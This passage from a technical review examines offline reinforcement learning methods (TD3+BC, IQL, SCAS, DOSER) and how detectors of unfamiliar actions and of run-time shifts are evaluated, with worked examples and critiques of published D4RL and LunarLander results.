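where a is the recorded action in state s. They set λ to 2.5 divided by the average size of the Q-values. Multiplying every reward by ten then divides λ by ten, so the scale of the rewards doesn't affect the balance between the two terms. The only other change is to rescale each state variable to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

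TD3+BC treats an action as less familiar the further it is from the recorded one. This works poorly when the data contain two distinct behaviours. If half the steering commands at a junction are −0.8 and half are 0.8, the average squared distance from them is 0.64 for going straight and 1.28 for either turn. The penalty is therefore twice as large for the turns the robot made as for going straight, which it never did.

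Changing the 2.5 in TD3+BC's formula for λ to 2 or 3 made almost no difference, while changing it to 1 or 4 lowered the scores on some tasks. A million training steps took 39 minutes, compared with more than four hours for CQL's published code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still recommends TD3+BC as a simple and strong baseline.

### Implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never evaluates an unrecorded action during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, add a network V(s) that estimates the value of the better recorded actions in each state. For every recorded pair, it minimises

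w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

where the weight w is τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s), and 1 − τ if it is below. At τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average of the Q-values. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action. The Q-network then learns from the target r + γV(s′), which needs no action from the policy.

IQL applies the uneven weights to Q-values rather than to individual outcomes. If it weighted outcomes directly, a wheel slip that happened to help the robot would make an ordinary action look good.

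How close V gets to the best action's value depends on how common that action is in the data. If the robot had turned left and right equally often, V at the junction would be 0.57 with τ = 0.7, the setting for the running robots. With 990 left turns and 10 right turns, V is only 0.502, and raising τ to 0.9, the setting for AntMaze, increases it only to 0.508.

The policy learns by weighted cloning, maximising

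exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s))) · ln π(a | s)

over the recorded pairs. With β = 3, the right turn gets a weight of 1.34 and the left turn 0.99, so the policy turns right about 1.3% of the time instead of 1%. A larger difference in value has much more effect, since an advantage of 1 multiplies the weight by 20. IQL therefore gives unrecorded actions no weight and rare ones little weight, unless the rare ones are much better. The policy can still produce an unrecorded action when it runs, because it is a normal distribution and may average two recorded behaviours.

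On D4RL's running-robot tasks, Kostrikov and colleagues found that IQL did about as well as CQL and TD3+BC. On the six AntMaze datasets, which require stitching, IQL averaged 63.0, CQL 50.6 and TD3+BC 27.3. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), which presents a new offline method, still uses IQL's value functions.

### Steering back to familiar states

CQL, TD3+BC and IQL train the policy only in recorded states, so its behaviour elsewhere is largely left to chance. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* adds training for states just outside the data. Its method, SCAS, works as follows:

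1. Train a dynamics model M on the recorded transitions.
2. Take a recorded step from s to s′, and add random noise to s to get a nearby state ŝ.
3. Let the policy choose an action in ŝ, and use M to predict the next state.
4. Penalise the policy by the squared distance between this prediction and s′, with more weight if s′ has a high value.

The penalty is

exp(α · (V(s′) − V(s))) · ‖M(ŝ, π(ŝ)) − s′‖²

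and the policy learns to keep it low while also maximising Q-values in the recorded states. Suppose a recorded step took the robot from 8 to 7 centimetres from the middle of a corridor, and the noise moves its starting position to 12 centimetres, where it has never been. The policy reduces the penalty by steering back towards 7 centimetres. If α is 5, a step that raised the value by 0.1 has a weight of 1.65, and one that lowered it by 0.1 has a weight of 0.61. The policy therefore learns to return to the better parts of the data.

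SCAS needs no OOD score because it creates its own unfamiliar states. But these states all lie near recorded ones, so SCAS gives little guidance to a robot that has strayed into a different corridor.

The penalty also discourages unfamiliar actions, because it favours actions that lead to recorded next states. It kept the Q-values close to the returns that the policy earned in 1,000 test episodes, whereas without it they diverged early in training. Two earlier state-correction methods, SDC and OSR, diverged unless they also used CQL's penalty.

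SCAS averaged 67.5 on 12 datasets for the running robots, using the same settings for all 12. IQL averaged 59.9 and CQL 59.1. About 93% of the lead over IQL came from the hopper, where SCAS scored 102.5 on the medium data and IQL scored 66.2. This may be because learning to recover matters more for a robot that falls easily, although SCAS gained little on the walker, which also falls. On AntMaze, SCAS averaged 68.5 and IQL 65.4, a small lead given that SCAS's score on one maze had a standard deviation of 16.7 across five seeds.

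The paper also compared the states that trained policies visited on halfcheetah-medium-expert. CQL and TD3+BC often reached low-value states outside the data, while SCAS stayed almost entirely within it. Yet SCAS scored 91.7 on that dataset and TD3+BC scored 90.7, so leaving the data seems to have lowered TD3+BC's score only slightly. The benefit of SCAS was clearer when the researchers added random noise to the policies' actions during some test steps, because SCAS then lost less performance than CQL, TD3+BC and SDC.

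### Penalising some flagged actions and rewarding others

Keeping a policy close to its data can also prevent improvement. Luo and colleagues counter this by adding a bonus proportional to ln(π(a | s) / π_β(a | s)) to the rewards in the data. If the new policy turns right half the time and the robot in the data did so 1% of the time, the logarithm is 3.9. The bonus applies only to recorded actions, so it never encourages going straight on, which the robot never did.

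DOSER, the method in *Beyond Penalization*, can encourage unrecorded actions too. When its diffusion detector flags an action, DOSER draws ten actions from its model of the behaviour policy and picks a\*, the one with the highest Q-value. A dynamics model then predicts the state s′ that follows the flagged action and the state s\* that follows a\*.

- **Harmful:** If s′ is unfamiliar, or V(s′) is lower than V(s\*), training pulls the flagged action's Q-value towards the lowest possible value. For the half-cheetah, this is −366.
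- **Beneficial:** Otherwise, training pulls the Q-value towards 0.9 · [Q(s, a\*) + V(s′) − V(s\*)].

Suppose a\* is the right turn, with a Q-value of 0.6, and the model predicts that going straight leads to a familiar state worth 0.1 more. The target for going straight is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. This is above the right turn's 0.6 but below the network's current estimate of 0.9, so training lowers the Q-value of an action that DOSER classifies as beneficial. If the predicted advantage were only 0.05, the target would be 0.585, and the right turn would still have the higher value. When Q-values are positive, a flagged action can end up with a higher Q-value than a\* only if its predicted advantage is more than a ninth of Q(s, a\*).

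The rule compares the values of the next states but leaves out the reward for the current step. The running robots earn reward at every step, so an action could earn less reward on that step and still count as beneficial.

The rule also depends on the dynamics model, which *Beyond Penalization* normally trains for 100,000 steps. Stopping after 10,000 or 20,000 steps produced worse policies on both half-cheetah datasets tested. The paper bounds the error in DOSER's Q-values, but the bound is loose. If γ is 0.99, rewards are at most 1 and the bound's unspecified constants are set to 1, a combined dynamics and detection error of 1% gives a bound of at least 99, while the largest possible Q-value is 100.

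An extra check on the dynamics model used an ensemble of five models and treated a flagged action as harmful if their predictions varied more than they did on 99% of the recorded data. The check filtered out fewer than 5% of actions and did not noticeably improve results on the half-cheetah. The paper suggests that the original model already generalises well, or that five models are too few to reveal its errors. The models may also make the same errors.

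### Which datasets produce the most flags

*Beyond Penalization* tracked the share of flagged actions on three half-cheetah datasets and found that it fell during training on all three. The share was highest on medium-expert, lower on medium and lowest on medium-replay. Far more flagged actions counted as beneficial than as harmful on medium and medium-replay, but the two groups were about equal on medium-expert.

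The paper's explanation is that medium-expert data are narrow, so the policy leaves them more often, and that they already contain expert behaviour, so there is less to gain by leaving. But DOSER also sets its threshold at the 80th percentile of the recorded errors for medium-expert and at the 99th for the other two datasets, so it would flag even the recorded actions about 20 times as often on medium-expert.

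The learned Q-values were also higher for actions DOSER classified as beneficial than for those it classified as harmful. This is weak evidence that the classifications were correct, because training pulls the Q-values of the two groups towards different targets. Taking the actions in the simulator would be a better test.

### Scores on nine datasets

The table gives average scores on the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets for the half-cheetah, hopper and walker. SCAS's average comes from its own paper, and the others come from *Beyond Penalization*.

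| Method | Treatment of unfamiliar actions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | Penalises distance from the recorded action | 75.3 |
| IQL | Never evaluates them | 77.0 |
| CQL | Lowers Q-values that are high relative to the data | 77.6 |
| SCAS | Favours actions that lead to recorded states | 85.0 |
| SVR | Penalises all actions outside the estimated support | 91.4 |
| A2PR | Guides the policy with the better actions from a VAE | 93.0 |
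| DOSER | Penalises some flagged actions and rewards others | 93.2 |

*Beyond Penalization* gives IQL's average as 83.3, but the nine IQL scores it lists average 77.0. The total of those nine scores is almost exactly what Kostrikov and colleagues report for these datasets, so 83.3 is probably a mistake.

Most of these scores come from earlier papers rather than a single experiment, and the choice of source can matter as much as the choice of method. CQL averages 77.6 in this table but 75.4 in the SCAS paper. When Fujimoto and Gu ran CQL themselves, apparently on the first version of the data, it averaged 48.0 and TD3+BC averaged 70.3. They also found that CQL's scores dropped sharply on many tasks when they removed changes to its network and training procedure that are separate from its main idea. A2PR's and DOSER's averages differ by only 0.2, too little to rank them.

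The larger gaps are more convincing, although the nine datasets contribute to them unevenly. DOSER leads IQL by 37.7 points on hopper-medium but by only 1.3 on walker2d-medium-expert, where every method in the table scores close to 110. DOSER scores 86.7 on walker2d-medium, below SVR (92.4) and A2PR (89.7). DOSER also uses thresholds and penalty strengths that vary by dataset, while SCAS uses the same settings throughout.

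On the Adroit pen task with the human data, DOSER scored 87.8 and SVR scored 73.1, but DOSER's standard deviation across four seeds was 14.7. The comparison also mixes dataset versions, because *Beyond Penalization* labels the pen results v1 but its IQL scores match those Kostrikov and colleagues reported for v0.

An average can also hide how unreliable a policy is. Fujimoto and Gu found that the performance of policies trained offline varied widely between test episodes and between late stages of training. Policies trained online with TD3 were much more consistent.

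### How much detection and selective treatment add

*Beyond Penalization* tested two simpler versions of DOSER with the same settings. The first penalises every flagged action, while the second penalises only the harmful ones and leaves the beneficial ones alone. The table gives average scores over four seeds, with standard deviations for the first version and the full method.

| Data | Penalise all flagged | Penalise only harmful | Full DOSER |
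|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 65.4 ± 1.1 | 67.2 | 67.5 ± 0.5 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | 58.8 ± 1.6 | 61.9 | 63.0 ± 1.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 94.9 ± 0.2 | 96.0 | 96.2 ± 0.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 102.1 ± 1.7 | 99.4 | 104.0 ± 0.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 104.2 ± 1.3 | 103.2 | 104.4 ± 0.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 108.3 ± 2.5 | 111.2 | 111.5 ± 1.6 |
| Walker, medium | 85.4 ± 0.4 | 85.8 | 86.7 ± 1.2 |
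| Walker, medium-replay | 94.1 ± 1.5 | 93.0 | 94.4 ± 1.3 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 110.8 ± 0.4 | 111.1 | 110.9 ± 0.2 |
| Average | 91.6 | 92.1 | 93.2 |

Selective treatment adds 1.6 points on average, with a standard error across seeds of about 0.3. The average gain is therefore probably real, but just over half of it comes from the half-cheetah. The gain of 4.2 points on halfcheetah-medium-replay is more than four times its standard error. On the hopper and walker datasets, the gains range from 0.1 to 3.2 points, and none is much more than twice its standard error.

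Sparing the beneficial actions accounts for 0.5 points of the gain, which is within the variation between seeds, and lowered the score on three datasets. The bonus adds the other 1.1 points. Nearly half of that comes from hopper-medium, where the version without the bonus varied most between seeds.

The experiment does not show how much detection contributes, because every version uses the diffusion detector. The closest comparison is with SVR, which also penalises unfamiliar actions uniformly but has no OOD score or threshold. DOSER's training code is partly based on SVR's. SVR averaged 91.4, almost the same as the 91.6 for DOSER with a uniform penalty. This version of DOSER scored 4.9 and 6.3 points higher than SVR on the half-cheetah's medium and medium-replay data, but 7.0 points lower on the walker's medium data. On this evidence, an explicit detector changes which tasks a method does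 well on but hardly changes its average score.

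## How accurate the detectors are on D4RL data

A good policy score does not show that the detector works. Tumay and colleagues trained five density models on D4RL medium-expert data after removing about a quarter of the samples. They tested how well each model recognised unfamiliar inputs, then used it to penalise rewards in simulated training. On the hopper task, a flow model was the best detector, and the policy trained with it scored 95.5. A diffusion model was the worst detector, but the policy trained with it scored 113.0. The diffusion model gave such low likelihoods that the penalty may have stayed near its maximum whatever the policy did.

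The gap between the two policies may come from a single bad run, because the flow model's score has a standard deviation of 29.8 across three seeds. Still, one policy scored high even though its detector could hardly tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Tumay and colleagues conclude that better detection generally gives better policies, with the hopper as an exception, but the evidence is weak. On the walker, the best detector also gave the best policy, but that policy scored 118.0 and three of the others scored 117.0. Testing a detector requires giving it inputs already labelled familiar or unfamiliar and counting its mistakes.

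### Counting correct and false flags

*Beyond Penalization* reports such a test of DOSER's diffusion detector. It uses 5,000 recorded state-action pairs from a D4RL dataset, which the paper does not name, and an altered copy of each pair with random noise added to the action. The noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1.0 or 5.0. The detector flags a pair if its denoising error exceeds the 99th percentile of the errors for recorded pairs. These are the counts for a noise level of 0.5:

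| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pairs | 2,910 | 2,090 |
| Recorded pairs | 43 | 4,957 |

Recall is the share of altered pairs that the detector flags, here 2,910 / 5,000 = 58.2%. The false-positive rate is the share of recorded pairs that it flags, 43 / 5,000 = 0.86%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 2,910 / 2,953 = 98.5%.

All three depend on the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the tests by Lu and colleagues, and here it is the probability that an altered pair scores higher than a recorded one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

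At a noise level of 0.5, DOSER's AUROC was 0.964, although the detector missed 42% of the altered pairs. Altered pairs usually score higher than recorded ones, but many still fall below a threshold that only about 1% of recorded pairs exceed. The mismatch between AUROC and performance at the threshold was much larger for one of the density models that Tumay and colleagues tested, which had a high AUROC but a threshold so badly placed that the model's accuracy was close to chance. Mittag and colleagues also use false-positive rates and alarm delays to interpret their run-time results.

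Recall rose to 96.6% at a noise level of 1.0 and 100% at 5.0, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000. The paper also gives the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). It prints 0.9876 for a noise level of 1.0, but the printed precision of 0.9912 and recall of 0.9664 give 0.9786, so two digits were probably swapped.

The false-positive rate of 0.86% mostly reflects the choice of the 99th percentile. The recorded pairs seem to come from the detector's training data, since the paper describes no held-out portion, so new recordings of the same behaviour policy might produce more false alarms. Tumay and colleagues set their thresholds to accept 99% of a validation set, but one of their models accepted only about half of the familiar test samples.

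### When unfamiliar actions are rare

Half the pairs in DOSER's test were altered, so precision is higher than it would be if out-of-distribution actions were rare. Suppose a policy proposes 10,000 actions and 1% of them are out of distribution. At the rates above, the detector flags about 58 of the 100 out-of-distribution actions and 85 of the other 9,900, so only about 41% of its flags (58 of 143) are correct. If 10% of the actions were out of distribution, 88% of its flags would be correct.

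Even if the detector found all 100 unfamiliar actions, its precision would be only 54%, because it would still raise 85 false alarms. To reach 90% precision with a recall of 58.2%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.07%, and the higher threshold needed for that would also lower recall. With a threshold at the 60th percentile, which DOSER uses for one of the pen datasets, the detector would flag about 3,960 of the 9,900 familiar actions, and at most 2.5% of its flags would be correct.

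The share of actions that a detector flags is therefore a poor estimate of the share that are unfamiliar. *RAMAC* reports such a share for trained policies, using its nearest-neighbour detector. If a detector's error rates are known, one can correct the share:

unfamiliar share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

If a detector with DOSER's rates at a noise level of 0.5 flags 5% of a policy's actions, the estimated share of unfamiliar actions is (0.05 − 0.0086) / (0.582 − 0.0086), or about 7.2%. This correction works only if the detector flags the policy's unfamiliar actions as often as it flags the altered ones.

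### How noise differs from a policy's mistakes

Large noise can make the test trivial. The running robots accept action values between −1 and 1, and noise can push a value outside that range. A program that only checks the range would flag every such action with no false alarms and no model of the data.

How often this happens depends on the recorded action. It is least likely when every value starts at 0, the middle of the range, so this case gives the range check's minimum recall. The table applies only if the altered actions were not clipped back into the range, and *Beyond Penalization* does not mention clipping.

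| Noise level | Diffusion detector's recall | Range check's minimum recall, hopper (3 values) | Range check's minimum recall, half-cheetah (6 values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.2% | 13% | 24% |
| 1.0 | 96.6% | 68% | 90% |
| 5.0 | 100% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

We can therefore learn almost nothing about the diffusion model from the perfect result at a noise level of 5.0, and much of the result at 1.0 could also come from illegal actions. At a noise level of 5.0, clipping would put at least 84% of the action values exactly at a limit, so the test would then mainly measure whether the detector can identify extreme actions.

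The result at 0.5 is the most informative, but some of its labels may be wrong. In the random datasets, the recorded actions are spread across the whole legal range, so an altered action that stays within the range is as typical of the data as a recorded one. Varied data such as medium-replay may have the same problem to a lesser degree. Some of the 2,090 "missed" pairs may therefore contain familiar actions that the detector correctly accepted.

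Noisy actions also differ from the actions that cause trouble in training. Noise moves an action in a random direction, whereas a policy moves its actions toward higher Q-values. Noise also moves actions a long way, typically about 1.2 units at a noise level of 0.5 in the half-cheetah's six action dimensions. A policy might settle on an overrated action only 0.2 units from the data, which would be harder to detect than most of the altered pairs. The weaker half-cheetah results of Lu and colleagues with exploiting policies show that this difference can matter.

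### One dataset against another

The other common design avoids artificial actions. One trains the detector on one D4RL dataset and treats another dataset for the same robot as out of distribution. *Beyond Penalization* does this with three pairs, sampling 5,000 state-action pairs from each dataset:

| Robot | Familiar | Labelled out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | medium | medium-expert |
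| Hopper | medium-expert | medium-replay |
| Walker | medium-replay | medium |

The paper reports clearly larger denoising errors on the second dataset in every pair, but it only plots them and gives no recall or AUROC.

The labels are also doubtful. Half of the half-cheetah's medium-expert data is medium-level data, which a good detector should accept. Suppose a detector separates the expert half perfectly and cannot tell the medium half from its training data. Its AUROC on these labels would be

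0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

With a threshold at the 99th percentile, a detector trained on the medium dataset would have a recall of about 50.5% on medium-expert if it flagged all of the expert half and 1% of the medium half. A detector with a much higher recall would be flagging behaviour that it had seen in training. Testing on the expert dataset instead would remove this overlap.

The walker labels have a similar problem, because the last part of the medium-replay data should resemble the medium data. The hopper pair is the most convincing of the three, since medium-replay includes data from early in the policy's training and medium-expert does not.

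Even with clean labels, this design mixes unfamiliar actions with unfamiliar states. In an unfamiliar state, DOSER's action model may reconstruct even a sensible action badly, so a large error could come from either the action or the state.

Run-time tests can also mislead. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that eight of 15 detectors could separate made-up labels on entirely clean data.

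### Labels from the simulator

Lu and colleagues, who did not propose a detector of their own, labelled each transition separately. In their test with exploiting policies, they used the simulator to find the steps with the largest prediction errors and labelled these as positive. In a second version, the positives were the steps farthest from any recorded state-action pair. The table gives the results for the combined standard deviation of an ensemble, averaged over the hopper and half-cheetah datasets. Random scores would give an average precision equal to the share of positives.

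| Steps labelled positive | Model error: AUROC | Model error: average precision | Distance: AUROC | Distance: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Top 5% | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Top 1% | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

As positives become rarer, the AUROC rises while the average precision falls by more than half. The base-rate effect thus appears in measured results too. When 1% of steps are positive, an average precision of 0.25 is still 25 times the chance level.

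The two kinds of label often disagree about the same step. In one simulated hopper trajectory, the model made a large error at a point close to its training data and later predicted accurately at a point far from that data. Errors also tended to come in short spikes, after which the trajectory could return to states near the training data.

Using an ensemble does not guarantee a useful score. Lu and colleagues also used the same kind of ensemble to compute the variance of the log-likelihoods that the networks give to a predicted next state, and a measure of how far one network's predicted distribution differs from that of the rest. These scores had AUROCs of only 0.66 and 0.59 for the worst 10% of model errors. They suggest that both scores depend too heavily on the exact shape of each network's predicted distribution.

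### Comparing detectors with each other

DOSER's noise test includes no other detector, so it cannot show whether the diffusion model is better than a simpler one. *Beyond Penalization* makes that comparison in a small one-dimensional task. An agent at a position between −10 and 10 takes steps of between −1 and 1, and its reward is higher the closer it is to 0. Each of two datasets has 500,000 transitions. In the expert data, every step is within 0.05 of the best one, and in the medium data it is within 0.5. Four scores then rate every combination of position and step:

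- the diffusion model's denoising error
- disagreement among five dynamics networks
- the variance of a Q-network's output over 20 passes with dropout
- the reconstruction error of a conditional VAE

According to the paper, only the diffusion score separated recorded from unrecorded steps across the whole space. The VAE came second, while the ensemble and dropout rated many unrecorded steps as familiar. The paper shows these results as coloured maps and gives no error rates.

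The task puts the ensemble at a disadvantage. If the next position is the old position plus the step, as the description suggests, five networks can learn that rule from the recorded steps and apply it correctly to the others, so their predictions would agree because they are correct. The paper's explanation is instead that the ensemble confuses lack of data with randomness, but the paper describes no randomness in the agent's movement. The task also doesn't test the VAE's supposed weakness with distinct behaviours, because the recorded steps at almost every position form a single cluster around the best step.

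The dropout result need not contradict the more favourable one in *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which concerned unfamiliar states, not actions.

*Beyond Penalization* also tested its diffusion score on three standard anomaly-detection datasets from outside reinforcement learning. Its F1 was slightly higher than that of the best earlier method on KDDCUP (0.990 against 0.984), far higher on Arrhythmia (0.955 against 0.520) and lower on KDDCUP-Rev (0.931 against 0.989). These results make it unlikely that the diffusion score works only on robot data, but they don't show how well it detects a policy's unfamiliar actions.

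Tumay and colleagues ran a broader comparison on D4RL data. For each robot, they took five trajectories, shifted every state and action value by the same amount, added a little noise, and mixed the shifted samples with the originals. A VAE did best on the half-cheetah, and a flow model did best on the hopper and the walker. According to the paper, a VAE suits the half-cheetah data because they form two distinct groups, while a model with an exact density better handles the many outliers in the other two datasets.

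This test is easier than it may look. The half-cheetah's samples have 23 dimensions, so shifting each dimension by 0.5 moves a sample by 2.4 units. Shifting every joint position and velocity together can also produce postures that the robot would never reach.

The diffusion model had the lowest AUROC of the five, but this does not necessarily contradict DOSER's results, because Tumay and colleagues scored samples by estimated likelihood instead of denoising error. They estimated the likelihood from a small selection of the model's roughly 1,000 noise steps, and the estimates were extreme. On the hopper, the average negative log-likelihood was about 355,000, compared with −8 for another of the five models. The noise the model predicted, pooled across samples, looked almost the same for familiar and shifted data, but they point out that individual samples could still differ in their denoising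 error. Neither paper tested the other's score, so it is unknown whether denoising error would have detected the shifted samples.

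## Detecting shift while a trained policy runs

Those tests score samples separately, so the order of the samples doesn't matter. A detector that monitors a running policy receives states in sequence and can use the result of each action. It also has to raise an alarm in time. If a robot moves 30 centimetres per step and the detector takes 10 steps to detect a sticking wheel, the robot travels three metres before the alarm. The policy's reactions also affect the evidence, so a fault may leave little trace if the policy corrects for it well.

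### Errors in predicting the next state

The most direct signal is the difference between the predicted and the observed next state. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains several networks to predict a distribution over next states. At each step it draws several candidates from each network and measures how far the closest one is from the observed state:

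zₜ = minₘ,ₖ ‖sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁⁽ᵐ'ᵏ⁾‖²

The subscript m indexes the networks and k indexes the candidates. Unlike disagreement between networks, this score can reveal a mistake that all the networks make, such as failing to predict the locked door, but only after the robot has hit the door.

Taking the closest candidate keeps ordinary randomness from raising the score. If the candidates on the waxed patch are 8, 19, 27 and 33 centimetres, a move of 30 centimetres is only 3 centimetres from the nearest one. But when the candidates are widely spread, one of them can also be close to the result of a fault.

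A policy that already has a dynamics model can use it for monitoring. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) tracks a model's errors in predicting observations and rewards, and flags errors more than three standard deviations from their rolling mean. The reward errors help show whether a change affects the task. However, the rolling mean adapts to slow wear and could hide it.

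### Features of a time window

Some faults are visible only over several steps. Suppose a position sensor is normally off by about 2 centimetres, equally often to the left and right. If dust on the sensor then makes every reading 2 centimetres too far left, each reading still looks ordinary, but with the normal, independent errors, ten in a row would fall on the same side only about 0.2% of the time.

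*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) introduced DEXTER, a detector for such patterns. DEXTER takes the last 10 values of each state variable and computes a large set of statistics, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then scores the statistics for each variable. The forest repeatedly splits the training data at random values, and a point counts as unusual if a few splits can separate it from the rest. DEXTER averages the scores over the state variables.

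### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) detector can turn any of these scores into an alarm. It adds up the amounts by which the score exceeds its normal average:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā − k)

Aₜ is the current score, Ā is its average in normal operation, and k is a small allowance that lets the sum S shrink back toward zero when nothing is wrong. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h.

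Suppose a robot's prediction error averages 1.0 centimetre, k is 0.2 and h is 2.0. A wheel begins to stick at step 5.

| Step | Error (cm) | Error − 1.2 | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.1 (alarm) |

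The alarm comes four steps after the fault begins. A detector that flags single errors above 2.5 centimetres would have missed the fault. No threshold on single errors separates the two periods, because the error at step 2 is larger than the one at step 7. Raising h to 4.0 would make false alarms rarer but roughly double the delay.

Nasvytis and colleagues combine DEXTER with CUSUM, without the allowance k, to make DEXTER+C. They set the threshold h from the highest sums in fault-free episodes, so that only 1% of such episodes should trigger an alarm. But their published pseudocode resets negative sums to zero only during monitoring, not when it sets h. If two scores deviate by −3 and then +2, the sum peaks at 0 without the reset and at 2 with it. This would make h too low, so more than 1% of fault-free episodes would trigger an alarm.

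### Benchmarks from 2021 to 2024

In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021), Danesh and Fern tested prediction error with CUSUM in seven simulated environments, including versions of the hopper, half-cheetah and walker. They used four sensor faults and four dynamics faults, such as wind or altered gravity. Averaged over four prediction models, the AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96 for sensor faults and between 0.77 and 0.83 for dynamics faults.

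The detectors raised an alarm about five to seven steps after a fault began, but they also raised false alarms on roughly 10% of normal steps. Random alarms at that rate would produce one within about 10 steps, so the short delays are not very impressive. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead helped with a slowly drifting sensor, but the detector then has to wait 10 or 20 steps to check each prediction.

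Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the uncertainty of the policy's own networks. They changed the physics of two simple control tasks, CartPole and Pendulum, and corrupted the images in the video game Pong. On CartPole, an ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.993 when the pole was four times its normal length. On Pendulum, the ensemble reached 0.619, below the 0.727 that dropout reached. These are each method's best results over many altered versions of each task, so they overstate typical performance.

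Nasvytis and colleagues argued that earlier tests relied too much on noise that was independent from step to step. They trained policies with independent noise and then made the noise correlated over time without changing its strength. DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 30 of 32 such tests, while PEDM was often close to chance. PEDM did better on severe physical faults in CartPole. Combined with CUSUM, it raised an alarm within three steps on average, while DEXTER+C took at least 50. But a high AUROC did not guarantee a quick alarm. For one severe fault on a robot arm, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98 but took 192 steps on average to raise an alarm, nearly the whole episode.

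DEXTER may compute far more features than it needs. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaced DEXTER's 794 features per variable with only the window's average and a measure of how similar the latest value is to the others. By the paper's published scores, DEEDEE beat DEXTER in 16 of 24 tests with correlated noise and tied in one. It trained in about two seconds instead of 20 minutes, but one of its settings needed tuning on 100 extra episodes.

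### OOD-RL-Bench

OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues released in July 2026, compares eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly. The policy is a deep Q-network that lands a simulated spacecraft in LunarLander, a task with eight state variables and four engine commands. The detectors learn from 30 normal runs of up to 500 steps. Each anomaly appears in 20 test runs, starting at step 166.

The table gives averages over all nine anomalies. A delay of 334 steps means that the detector never raised an alarm.

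| Detector | What it measures | AUROC | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 271.9 |
| Window features | Unusual statistics over recent steps | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | Low estimated density of the state | 0.730 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Differences between predictions | 0.720 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 0.705 | 130.3 |
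| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the centre of the data, scaled by their spread | 0.649 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | How fast similar trajectories separate | 0.539 | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | Accumulated deviations | 0.495 | 145.5 |

The next table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each anomaly. The false-positive rate uses a threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous steps, while the delay uses the detector's actual threshold.

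| Anomaly | Best detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | Delay (steps) | Shortest delay of any detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Window features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sensor readings drop to zero | Window features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled over time | Window features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
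| Stuck engine command | Kernel density | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Larger movements per step | PEDM | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297.3 | 26.9 |
| Movements that grow gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326.1 | 81.3 |
| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.697 | 84.6% | 322.8 | 72.6 |
| Larger movements only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334.0 | 145.9 |

The first four anomalies are easy to detect at the strengths tested. Changes in the dynamics are much harder to detect when they are small. PEDM's AUROC was 0.927 when each movement was 2.2 times its normal size, but 0.608 when each movement was 15% larger than normal.

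PEDM's long delays come largely from its threshold, which is the highest score on held-out normal data, whereas most other detectors use a high percentile. PEDM can therefore go hundreds of steps without raising an alarm, even when it ranks anomalous steps above normal ones. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. For the larger movements, window features offer a better compromise, with an AUROC of 0.899 and a delay of 26.9 steps.

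Random alarms probably explain some of the short detection delays here too. Window features had the shortest detection delay for delayed observations, at 72.6 steps, but their AUROC was only 0.533, barely above chance.

Delayed observations are hard to detect because each one is a real state from up to 10 steps earlier, so a density model does not flag it as unusual. A dynamics model is given a real change of state paired with the wrong action, and it can detect the mismatch only if the wrong action and the correct one have different effects. The benchmark adds the delay after the run has ended, so the test leaves out any overcorrection by a policy acting on old readings.

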